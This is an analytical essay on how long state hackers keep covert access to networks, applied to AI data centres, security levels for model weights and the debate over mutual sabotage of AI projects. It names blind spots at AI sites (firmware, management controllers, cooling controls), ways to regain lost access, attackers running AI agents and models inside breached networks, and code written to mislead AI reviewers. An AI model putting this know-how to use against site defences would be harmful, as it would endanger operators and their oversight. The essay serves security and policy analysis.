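Backup footholds also fail over time. Vaupel and Yashin describe a machine that keeps running as long as either of two components works. It seldom fails at first, but if it is still running after a long time, it is probably down to one component, so its failure rate rises. In the example with three independent footholds, an intruder who still has access after five years has exactly one foothold left in 94 per cent of cases. To keep all three, the intruder has to notice each loss and go back in to replace it.

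### Losing access and getting back in

Volt Typhoon and the FSB did not depend on unbroken access. An intruder who stays for 393 days on average, is locked out for 180 days and then breaks in again has access 69 per cent of the time (393 / (393 + 180)). The intruder can repeat this cycle for as long as the programme runs, even though only 1 per cent of individual stays would last five years.

The difference is largest for a state preparing for a war that may never come. Suppose the order to attack arrives at a constant rate, averaging once in ten years. If an intruder plants access that lasts 393 days on average and never repairs it, that access has about a 10 per cent chance of lasting until the order comes. An intruder who keeps getting back in has nearly a 70 per cent chance of being inside at that point. Reliable access for years therefore depends mostly on the attacker's continued effort,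 and much less on how well anyone hid the original implant.

The 69 per cent could be too high, partly because an intruder who gets in still needs time to prepare an attack. The attackers who hit Ukraine's grid needed about nine months. If every stay lasted 393 days and the first 270 went on preparation, the intruder would have usable access only 21 per cent of the time. Preparation should go faster on later stays, since the intruder already knows the network and may still have its diagrams. Defenders are also likely to search harder and cut off more outside connections when a war looks close, which is when the intruder most needs the access.

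The 180-day absence is also a guess. It could be much shorter for a group with a ready supply of new ways in, such as VOLTZITE, which took over another group's access to an American utility within days. It could be far longer at an organisation that has rebuilt its network after an intrusion and now knows what to look for.

Tierney and colleagues' cost estimate gives some idea of the effort constant renewal takes. They estimate that the US Marine Corps would need about $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyberweapons working. If it kept exactly five, each would cost $5 million to $15 million a year. The study is about weapons built on software flaws, so the estimate would not include the staff who maintain access to a particular target.

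### When to use access that may not last

The owner of such access has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this decision mathematically. The model covers any "cyber resource", meaning a way of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers, whether for spying or sabotage.

In the model, persistence (P) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner leaves it unused, and stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it. The owner knows the stakes today but only how likely each level of stakes is later. The discount rate (w) reduces the value of later gains. At w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now.

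The owner's policy is a threshold, the lowest stake at which it is worth acting. Let p be the chance that a year's stake reaches the threshold and G the average stake in the years when it does. If the owner acts, the value is G plus wSV, where V is the value of having a working resource. If the owner waits, it is wPV. Weighting the two by their probabilities and solving for V gives

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)].

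Suppose each year's stake is the roll of a fair die. Let w = 0.9 and S = 0.1, so using the resource nearly always destroys it. With a threshold of 4, the owner acts in half the years (p = 0.5) for an average gain of 5. If persistence is 0.9, the value is 2.5 / (0.19 + 0.36), or 4.55. The same calculation gives the values for the other thresholds.

| Lowest stake at which the owner acts | Value at persistence 0.9 | Value at persistence 0.3 |
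|---|---|---|
| 1 (always act) | 3.85 | **3.85** |
| 2 | 4.22 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 4.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | **4.55** | 3.05 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 3.23 | 1.32 |

When persistence is 0.9, the best policy is to wait for a stake of at least 4. When it is 0.3, the best policy is to act immediately, whatever the stake, because the resource will probably be gone by next year. Greater stealth also favours acting sooner, because an owner who can use the resource repeatedly has little reason to save it. In Axelrod and Iliev's own figures, with persistence at 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1.

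Access with a 393-day mean has a persistence of about 0.4. At that level, the best policy in the model is to act on anything above the lowest stake, which is barely better than acting at once. Access with the 122-day espionage median has a persistence of 0.13, and the attacker should act immediately. Spies behave much like this, copying files as soon as they can.

Volt Typhoon is not known to have used its access for sabotage. It may be waiting because it expects much higher persistence, since it keeps repairing its access and getting back in, or because the stakes are very uneven. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which are closer to international politics, where a few events matter far more than the rest. With stealth still at 0.1, an owner with persistence of 0.9 should then wait for stakes of 16, but one with persistence of 0.4 should still act at 4. However,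 if peacetime sabotage would only harm the state behind it, that state will wait for a war even when its access is unlikely to last. The group's waiting alone is therefore not evidence that its access is durable.

Instead of planting access early, an attacker could keep an unused flaw in reserve and break in later. Ablon and Bogart's average of 6.9 years for zero-days corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87 at a constant rate, more than twice that of access with the BRICKSTORM mean. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that their dataset is small and may be unrepresentative. A saved flaw also provides only a way in, so a saboteur who waits until the crisis to use it has no time for the months of preparation that the attacks in Ukraine required. The saboteur may also find that the target no longer runs the affected software.

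Axelrod and Iliev treat persistence as fixed, which amounts to a constant hazard rate. With the mixed footholds described earlier, persistence would be 0.09 in the first year and 0.88 in the second. A new foothold would then be worth using at once, while one that had already lasted a year would be worth saving. Axelrod and Iliev assume the owner knows whether a foothold has lasted, which this choice requires, but checking on planted access risks discovery.

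Axelrod and Iliev's cases are a weak test of their model. Stuxnet fits the model. They argue that it had good stealth and, because it relied on four zero-days, low persistence, so its makers were right to use it quickly. But they explain China's everyday spying by either low persistence or high stealth, and with both explanations available, the model could hardly have been wrong. The model is mainly useful for showing which quantities matter. They say the hardest of these to estimate is the gain from an attack.

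In *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, the manuscript of the same article, Axelrod and Iliev also apply the model to defenders. The more effort people put into finding software flaws, the sooner somebody else will find and report the one an attacker is saving. This lowers the flaw's persistence, so the attacker should be willing to use it at lower stakes. Better bug-hunting could therefore lead attackers to use their resources earlier and over smaller matters, though each resource would also be worth less to them. Axelrod and Iliev also warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by the attacks they see in quiet times, since an attacker with a durable resource has good reason to wait.

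## How AI compute is built, guarded and searched

How long an intruder keeps access depends heavily on which machines they have compromised. A large AI site contains most of the kinds of machine in the cases described so far, from office laptops to cooling pumps. A spy there usually wants a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. A saboteur would be more interested in spoiling a training run or shutting the site down.

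### The layers of an AI site

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, divides the computing part of an AI data centre into four zones. Users connect through the access zone, administrators run the cluster from the management zone, and the other two contain the chips and the stored data. The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling controls, the suppliers and the staff to a companion project. The company's offices are usually elsewhere, but people there log in to the cluster.

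The table gives rough judgements for a typical site. Owners publish little about how often they replace equipment, so the third column is based on common practice rather than measurements.

| Layer | How well the owner can usually watch it | How often it changes | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices and accounts | Well, apart from forgotten accounts | Laptops every few years; an account may last as long as the job | Microsoft's test account |
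| Cluster management | Poorly in places | Frequent updates, but one system may run several clusters | vCenter in the BRICKSTORM cases |
| Servers and their firmware | Operating system well, firmware poorly | Software often; hardware when the chips retire | Routers that Salt Typhoon altered |
| Network equipment | Traffic at the boundary well; internal traffic and the devices themselves poorly | Mostly with the cluster | BRICKSTORM and Salt Typhoon |
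| Power and cooling controls | Poorly | Rarely; they may outlast several generations of chips | Littleton and Petro Rabigh |
| Suppliers | Hardly at all | Contracts may last for years | SolarWinds |
| Staff | Depends on the job | People may stay for years | North Korean IT workers |

Cluster management deserves the most attention because it reaches everything else. Each server contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the server remotely. Cluster management also includes the software that assigns jobs to the chips and updates the firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that a compromise of cluster management can cascade across a cluster, and recommends treating the management network as one of the company's most sensitive. EDR does not normally run on the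 controllers, a weakness they share with the appliances in the BRICKSTORM cases.

Reinstalling a server's operating system removes ordinary malware but not malware in the firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list the management controllers and the firmware that starts the server among the threats to AI data centres.

The network inside a cluster is hard to monitor. During training the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, and the Foundation for American Innovation finds that monitoring techniques from ordinary company networks may not work at such volumes. The networks that link the chips often have no point where anyone could inspect the traffic. The owner can still monitor what enters and leaves the site, so an intruder who needs instructions from outside is most exposed at that boundary.

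A thorough search may also mean stopping work, as when MITRE took its whole research network offline. A $2 billion data centre with a useful life of five years costs about $1.1 million a day whether or not it is in use, so an owner with only a faint suspicion of an intrusion might well put off a week-long search.

Access to a cooling controller may be enough for sabotage, because the chips overheat without cooling, though attackers can't copy a model from one. These controllers often have little monitoring, like the control systems at the utilities Volt Typhoon entered.

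Suppliers give an intruder a way in that the site's owner can't see. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German supplier of data-centre power equipment, in which hackers got into the company's systems and financial data. AI companies also have less leverage over their suppliers than most large customers do, because only a few firms make the specialised hardware.

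### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. Several later papers and draft standards use this scale. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of AI companies.

| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Independent layers of security |
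|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | – |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

In RAND's security levels, the same state can be an SL4 or an SL5 threat, depending on how much it cares about the target. SL4 covers operations that leading states can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 covers the few they care about most. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying only that a company at that level could "plausibly" claim to stop most attacks.

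At SL4, the company isolates the machines that store the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them, and strictly controls which programs may run. It also continuously checks every device with access for signs of compromise, and its security team must be able to find zero-days itself. Searching without waiting for an alert should shorten an intruder's stay on any machine the checks cover.

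At SL5, the weights are kept on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. Software and hardware come from the company or an extremely reliable source, and security takes priority over keeping the service running. RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve this and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

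The limit on outgoing data forces an attacker to stay hidden for longer to steal model weights. At one megabit per second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 185 days, whereas Mandiant's median espionage case stayed hidden for 122 days. The limit is much less useful against sabotage, because a saboteur has hardly any data to send out.

RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights. It does not cover tampering with a model or disruption to a site, so a company could reach SL4 with poorly protected cooling. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes corresponding SL4 and SL5 standards for protection against tampering, and a later RAND report extends the scale to algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model.

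An isolated network is harder to enter and harder to stay in. The intruders who lasted for years in other networks kept returning to repair their access, and in an isolated network each return has to cross the air gap. But isolation is rarely perfect. One of RAND's experts said that tests of classified networks found unintended communication about 300 times a year. RAND also cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 sets of malware over 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. Many of them operated undetected for years.

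RAND overstates dwell time when it writes that most advanced persistent threats last for years before discovery. It cites Ablon and Bogart, who measured how long zero-day exploits survive, not how long intruders stay. Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage intrusions is only four months.

The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operations. So even a company that met every SL5 requirement would not know how long such a state could stay in its network.

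### How secure AI developers are

In April 2025 the brothers Edouard and Jeremie Harris published a study warning that all of the top AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. Their consultancy, Gladstone AI, advises the American government on AI security. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the brothers spent a year on the research and visited a data centre run by a leading American technology company, together with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage.

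The Harrises also interviewed officials, data-centre operators and former AI company staff. They heard of one attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a top company's AI data centre. In another, attackers targeted a single component whose loss would have shut the site for months, but they failed. The study describes a possible attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. Repairs could take that long partly because many critical parts come mostly or only from China.

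A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses through which a state could steal model weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal messaging system, and it stayed open for months. OpenAI replied that the claims seemed outdated and did not reflect its current security.

One site visit and some interviews are weak evidence for a claim about every data centre. The public version also leaves out the details of the attacks, so outsiders can't check them. The general conclusion is still plausible, because the sites share many suppliers and RAND had said a year earlier that nobody could reach SL5. But the study is about whether a state could get in and what damage it could do, and the published account gives no dwell time for either incident.

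Outside assessments of the companies' security level differ. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company met SL3 in July 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts the leading developers at roughly SL3. Security may have improved in between, or the two assessments may be based on different interpretations of the scale.

The companies rarely use RAND's scale to describe the security they have achieved. Anthropic says it has implemented its own "ASL-3" standard, which is meant to protect weights against most attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, but this does not show what is in place. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also cites a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic describes two measures related to SL4. One allows only approved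 programs to run. The other limits outgoing data through the network, whereas RAND specifies limiting it in hardware.

These measures don't put Anthropic at SL4, because RAND holds that strength in one area does not make up for gaps in another. According to the essay, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day the company announced the model's limited release. Like the intruders at FireEye, the group got in through a supplier. It used the model, but the essay does not say that it copied the weights.

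In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI companies were hiring from American intelligence agencies to defend themselves against foreign spies (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit the building where its Superintelligence Lab works.

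The companies have reason to worry about their staff. Constantin mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that it expects people with false identities to keep applying for jobs. North Korean IT workers have got jobs at other companies that way. Former intelligence officers should be good at spotting such applicants, but they are less likely to help against an intruder in a server's firmware.

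### Work towards the fifth level

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. Several groups are now working on one. Speakers at a July 2026 workshop presented a RAND standard for SL3, a government framework for AI data centres and a draft standard for SL5 (workshop agenda, NIST 2026).

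The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose participants include security staff from AI companies. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

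Under the draft, a company would do its AI research on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the weights would be kept in even more isolated "enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code could run. Even an employee with the highest clearance could not be alone there. This would make living off the land much harder, because a stolen password would not let an intruder run new code or enter the room.

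Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips do not provide all the protection they want. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely partly on the server's main processor to keep a model's memory separate, and makers of commercial chips do not design them to withstand physical attacks. New hardware features take years to develop. The researchers also say it is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

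In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 sites that RAND argues companies could build with proven technology. This is a big change from RAND's position in 2024, but the design is only for inference (running a finished model), not training. The site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. The design is still unproven in practice, and RAND calls for more detailed design work and prototypes. No AI company appears to have claimed SL5 for its existing clusters.

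### New clusters and old chips

AI companies are adding compute so fast that an intruder who keeps all their existing access may still reach a shrinking share of the total. Lee cites a forecast that global demand for data centres will triple by 2030, with AI responsible for nearly 70 per cent of it. If demand triples between 2025 and 2030, it grows by about 25 per cent a year.

There is much less public information on how quickly companies retire AI chips. The table assumes that companies replace 20 per cent of their machines each year, chosen at random, and that capacity grows as forecast. The figures in the last column are lower than those in the middle one because the old machines make up a smaller share of the total as capacity grows.

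| Years after the break-in | Chance that a given machine is still in use | Share of capacity on machines that existed at the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |

An intruder with a foothold on one server in 2025 would thus have a one-in-three chance of still having that server in 2030, even if nobody searched for the intrusion. By then, about nine tenths of capacity would be on newer machines. The forecast covers data centres of all kinds, and capacity for training the most advanced models may well grow faster, which would make the old machines' share even smaller.

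An intruder with access to an old cluster does not automatically gain access to a new one. The new cluster may be in another state, with different chips, its own network and new passwords, and the company may have no reason to connect the two. The most valuable work usually moves to the newest machines, so an intruder in the old cluster could keep full access to computers that no longer hold anything important. The intruder at Littleton's utility did not have this problem, because a town's pumps and power lines stay in place.

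But some things carry over from one cluster to the next. The same engineers may run both with the same accounts, copy the management software and its settings, and buy from the same suppliers. If an intruder has altered something the company copies, the company may unknowingly install the foothold in the new cluster, much as SolarWinds' customers installed the SUNBURST backdoor. Replacing hardware therefore protects best against footholds in the hardware.

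Replacing chips also does little to secure the buildings that house them, since the power and cooling systems can stay in place. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to retrofit for better security. At a new site, the owner can choose suppliers, separate networks and check firmware before anything valuable arrives. Thiergart and colleagues focus on requirements like these, which companies have to plan years ahead.

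### AI in the search for intruders

AI affects how long access lasts partly by helping defenders find and fix flaws. Google's Big Sleep system looks for unknown vulnerabilities, and its CodeMender system writes patches, according to Gadget Review's *Google Confirms That AI-Powered Hacking Has Become An Industrial-Scale Threat*. Such tools should shorten the life of the zero-days that intruders hold in reserve and make it harder to get back in after an eviction, but they don't remove an intruder who is already inside.

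Finding an intruder who uses a network's own legitimate tools takes more analysts than most companies have. An AI system could search records all day from every machine that keeps logs, comparing each administrator's activity with the work that person was supposed to be doing. AI developers are unusually well placed to do this because they have the models and the chips. They would still miss anything the firmware and power controls don't record.

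Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may also try to mislead AI reviewers with code written for that purpose, and say that reliably detecting such code is an unsolved research problem. They therefore want people to review whatever the automated checks flag, and want all outside data kept in a separate area until it passes.

Intruders have AI too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. Google found it before the attacker's planned mass campaign and may have prevented the attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from a flaw's discovery to a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. At that speed, owners who take a week to install a patch are exposed for most of that week.

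AI also makes some intrusions much shorter. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes attackers who planned, built and ran a credential-theft campaign in under six hours. They collected more than 23,800 passwords, keys and other secrets. Some of the stolen keys might have given someone else undetected access for months.

More important for long stays, Google reported in September 2026 that hackers linked to China had installed AI models inside cloud systems they had broken into (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). One group, UNC6508, used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement.

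When hackers use a commercial AI service, the company that runs it may notice what they are doing, close their accounts and warn the victims. If they run a model on the victim's own machines instead, no AI provider sees their requests, and only the victim's own controls can detect the activity. This removes one source of the outside warnings that exposed many earlier intrusions, though other outsiders can still see the intruders' internet traffic. A large model also uses a lot of computing power, which gives the victim a new clue. A victim that is itself an AI company might notice the loss if it accounts for every hour of chip time, but an extra model would look less odd in a cluster full of models than at a hospital.

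CyberScoop reports that UNC6508 broke into a medical research university in September 2023 and remained active there until it was discovered in November 2025, a dwell time of just over two years. The report does not attribute the long stay to AI. The group had its own backdoor and stolen administrator passwords, which had been enough for other intruders to last as long.

By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own. Such agents could take over some of the constant maintenance that has made long access laborious, such as checking footholds and replacing lost ones. They would still have to connect to the victim's machines, and the defender's own AI could detect each connection.

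## Arguments over keeping access to AI compute for years

How long an intruder can keep access to AI compute matters a great deal to one theory of how states might restrain each other. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks, and whoever controlled it alone might be able to dominate every other country. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

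Delaney's review of the debate over artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, lists six kinds of sabotage that China might use against the United States. The mildest is cyberattacks on training runs and data centres, and the most extreme is nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the country. Delaney thinks China is much more likely to choose the milder kinds.

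The attackers who struck Kyivstar and Ukraine's power grid chose when to attack, but a state that relies on MAIM can't, because its rival decides when to begin the project that would provoke the attack. So access planted in 2026 might have to work in 2028 or in 2033.

### Reasons to think access could last

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can already sabotage the most advanced AI projects. They call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" and argue that fixing every weakness soon would take so much time and effort that a company would fall behind its competitors. They add that military hackers don't need a special reason to prepare attacks on a rival's data centres, because this is part of their job even when little is at stake.

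The point about military hackers fits past cases. Volt Typhoon got into American utilities years before any war, and American planners put implants in Iranian networks for a conflict that never came. The claim about lax security is harder to judge. Hendrycks and Khoja give no examples, and after they wrote in September 2025, AI companies hired former intelligence officers and began helping to draft much stricter standards. But the competitive pressure is real, because a week-long search for intruders can mean a week without training.

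Long intrusions into other networks also support the view that attackers could keep access to AI compute for years. Volt Typhoon kept some footholds for at least five years, mostly in places the owners could barely monitor. AI sites also have blind spots in server firmware and cooling controls.

Attackers can also work through people and suppliers. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service leaves no implant for defenders to find, can check whether the access still works without sending a signal, and may move to the new cluster when the company does. A contractor who maintains the cooling system could be just as useful. Delaney also mentions hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a site's grid connection, which requires no lasting access.

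A state that loses its access can also try to regain it, though how much this helps depends on how much warning it has. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people, as a reason for sabotage. They say most projections allow months to years between that step and superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, expresses less confidence. It notes that some people think the process could be too fast for a rival to identify and respond to.

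The length of warning matters a lot to an intruder who has just been locked out. If getting back in takes 180 days on average, with the same chance of success each day, the intruder has an 87 per cent chance of returning within a year but only a 15 per cent chance within 30 days. Preparing the attack then takes more time, which was about nine months for Ukraine's grid. A state that expects a year or two of warning can therefore tolerate losing access occasionally, while one that expects only a month needs to have access and an attack ready beforehand.

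### Reasons to think it would not

The owners of an important AI project would be looking for intruders. Kaspersky, FireEye, Microsoft and MITRE all found intruders in their networks within about eight months, though no one had told them that a foreign state would attack if their work went well. MAIM depends on making that threat known, which gives the people who guard the clusters a reason to search harder.

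Companies also keep building new clusters. The decisive project may run on a cluster built after the attacker gained access, and that access may not extend to it.

Security could also improve faster than hacking. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect the leading projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task) to become much better protected, perhaps with state backing. A developer could use large numbers of AI systems to fix flaws in its own software. Together with better surveillance, they write, this "may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible". States could then threaten only missile strikes, and a mistaken belief about what was happening in one data centre could start a war.

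Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this as a possibility, since nobody knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. They don't reject deterrence, because it might allow more time to make AI safer. Their argument is strongest for software. AI that repairs a training program doesn't stop an engineer who works for another government, and it may not be able to repair a cooling controller whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates.

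They also point out that even leading states find it hard to cause severe damage to a chosen target by hacking, and that very damaging cyberattacks have been rare even in wars. The attacks in Ukraine fit this, since months of work produced a blackout of a few hours and two days without phone service. A data centre may be more fragile than a power grid in one respect, because its staff can't cool thousands of chips by hand. But they can switch the chips off before the heat ruins them, so the owner loses time rather than equipment.

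#### Using the access may close the rest

Most cyberattacks on infrastructure work only once, because an attack reveals the flaw it used and the owner then fixes it. After a few serious incidents, AI companies might disconnect their most important clusters from outside networks, give each engineer access to less of the system and screen staff more strictly. These measures would also remove access the attacker had not yet used, including at companies it had never attacked.

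In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a list of research questions from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask whether repeated sabotage is possible for long. Both sides might run out of methods as they use up their existing ones and strengthen their defences. For example, an attacker who starts with five ways in, uses up three a year and finds one new one a year has none left after two and a half years. If each attack also leads the defender to close others, the attacker runs out sooner.

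A reader commenting on Delaney's review predicts roughly this course. Low-level hacking would slow both countries for a few years, until either training became cheap enough to hide, or the defences became too good and China, unwilling to use force, concentrated on its own AI instead.

Hendrycks and Khoja would see some benefit even if a rival improved its defences. A rival that has to protect itself against sabotage spends money and effort that would otherwise go into research. If it also refuses to negotiate or allow inspections, others can conclude that it wants to dominate them and consider stronger action. This is a reasonable defence of the strategy as a whole, but it means accepting that the hidden access might not survive. If that access were lost, the stronger action would have to be something other than hacking, or the attackers would need a new way into the network.

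#### Access deep enough for sabotage

A spy who reads researchers' email may learn when the decisive project begins, but stopping the project requires control of the machines that train the model, or of their power and cooling. A state that relies on MAIM needs both kinds of access at the same time, because it has to know when to strike and be able to do it. If it lacks either, its threat is empty, even though investigators might describe the intruder as having been in the company's network for years.

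### Whether sabotage would stop a project

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear strike is very likely to devastate its target, while sabotage of an AI project is "not guaranteed to succeed". The developer could rebuild the data centre, move the training to another one, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that a state without enough confidence in its own attack cannot make a credible threat. The state also has to fear retaliation, as the American government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

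In a reply under the article, someone who writes as an author of the original MAIM proposal says that automated AI research would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it. The writer of a second reply agrees that doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence, but says this is not yet a problem because AI companies have "terrible security" and there are few leading data centres. The same writer says states will eventually have to deal with it.

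That concession matters because, although poor security makes it easy to get in today, a threat meant to last until the 2030s depends on what companies fix before then.

The same reply suggests that stealing a rival's model could count as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. If so, a state that has fallen behind may need only enough access to spy, which takes less time to prepare. It could also copy the model as soon as possible instead of waiting years for the right moment. But according to Delaney's review, China has less compute, so it might not keep up even with the same models.

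Hendrycks and Khoja later replied to Wildeford and Delaney that nuclear deterrence is the wrong standard, because it threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM means disabling a dangerous project beforehand. It therefore doesn't matter whether the victim can tell who did it, or whether the attacker's forces would survive a first strike. This answers two of the objections but not the doubt about reliability, because a preventive attack has to stop the project, while retaliation only has to hurt enough. But Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only for some years, until states can agree on ways to inspect each other's AI projects.

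MIRI thinks sabotage would delay a project without preventing it. Developers follow a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference, and they can then restore the last good copy. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. An attack on AI chips would have to work on different equipment run by different organisations, and the owners would probably notice and cut the power before it spread to most of the chips.

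David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI essay, adds some evidence from tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects, but Abecassis had not seen it stop AI development, even when players used unrestricted hacking or military strikes. The exercises relied on assumptions about what sabotage can do, so the results reflect those assumptions more than they reflect real clusters.

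The length of the delay depends on which system the intruder can reach. Delaney counts sabotage as significant if it sets American AI back by at least six months. If a developer saves a copy of its model every day and notices every interference at once, each attack on the training software sets it back by at most a day or so, and the intruder would need about 180 attacks. Destroying a part that takes six months to replace could cause the same delay in one attack, if the developer has nowhere else to train. The cheap attack that the Harris brothers described would be of this kind. A foothold in the power and cooling controls may therefore be more useful to a saboteur than one among the researchers.

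### Security that is neither too strong nor too weak

Barnett and Scher argue that threats of sabotage can keep AI development in check only if security at the main projects is strong enough to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing dangerous models, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere.

On RAND's scale, this would mean something like SL3 or SL4, which should stop criminals but not a leading state's top-priority operations. Delaney likewise writes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should not want companies to pursue SL5. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states against hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

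Keeping security at that level on purpose would be difficult. A company can't leave a weakness that China can exploit but Russia can't, or one that allows sabotage but never theft. Its customers and investors would object if they found out the weakness was deliberate. A new hacking tool can also turn adequate security into poor security within weeks.

The requirement may be a little easier to meet than a single scale suggests, because a company could guard its models very closely against theft and still leave its power and cooling systems exposed to sabotage. But rival governments would still have to learn how far the project had got, and strong protection around the models and the researchers would make that harder.

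*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for RAND, recommends protecting AI projects rather than keeping them vulnerable. It proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's projects, and that AI infrastructure be hidden, dispersed and hardened. Mazarr doubts MAIM's threat of sabotage, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. This objection is stronger for missiles than for hacking, because one tainted SolarWinds update reached up to 18,000 customers. But the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them, and a saboteur would still need each copy to reach a system that mattered.

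In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue for making American AI infrastructure more resilient, so that the country can get through the transition to advanced AI without a disaster. A government that took this advice would remove the conditions for MAIM. An intruder who had counted on those conditions would find networks divided up, old equipment gone and spare capacity at other sites. The government could make these changes without knowing that the intruder was there.

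### The disclosure problem

To deter a rival, a state has to convince it that the threat can be carried out. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, recalls the joke in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it. Covert network access has the same problem as a deterrent, but if the state revealed the access to prove its threat, the rival would remove it.

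An AI company that learns of a stolen password can cancel it in a minute, so an attacker who reveals the access can quickly lose it. Nuclear states have been free to display their weapons because even an enemy who knows about them has no effective countermeasure, as *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* studies this choice for secret military capabilities in general. Revealing a capability can bring a state political advantage, but concealing it protects its usefulness in war. Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and if they doubt that the adversary can counter it.

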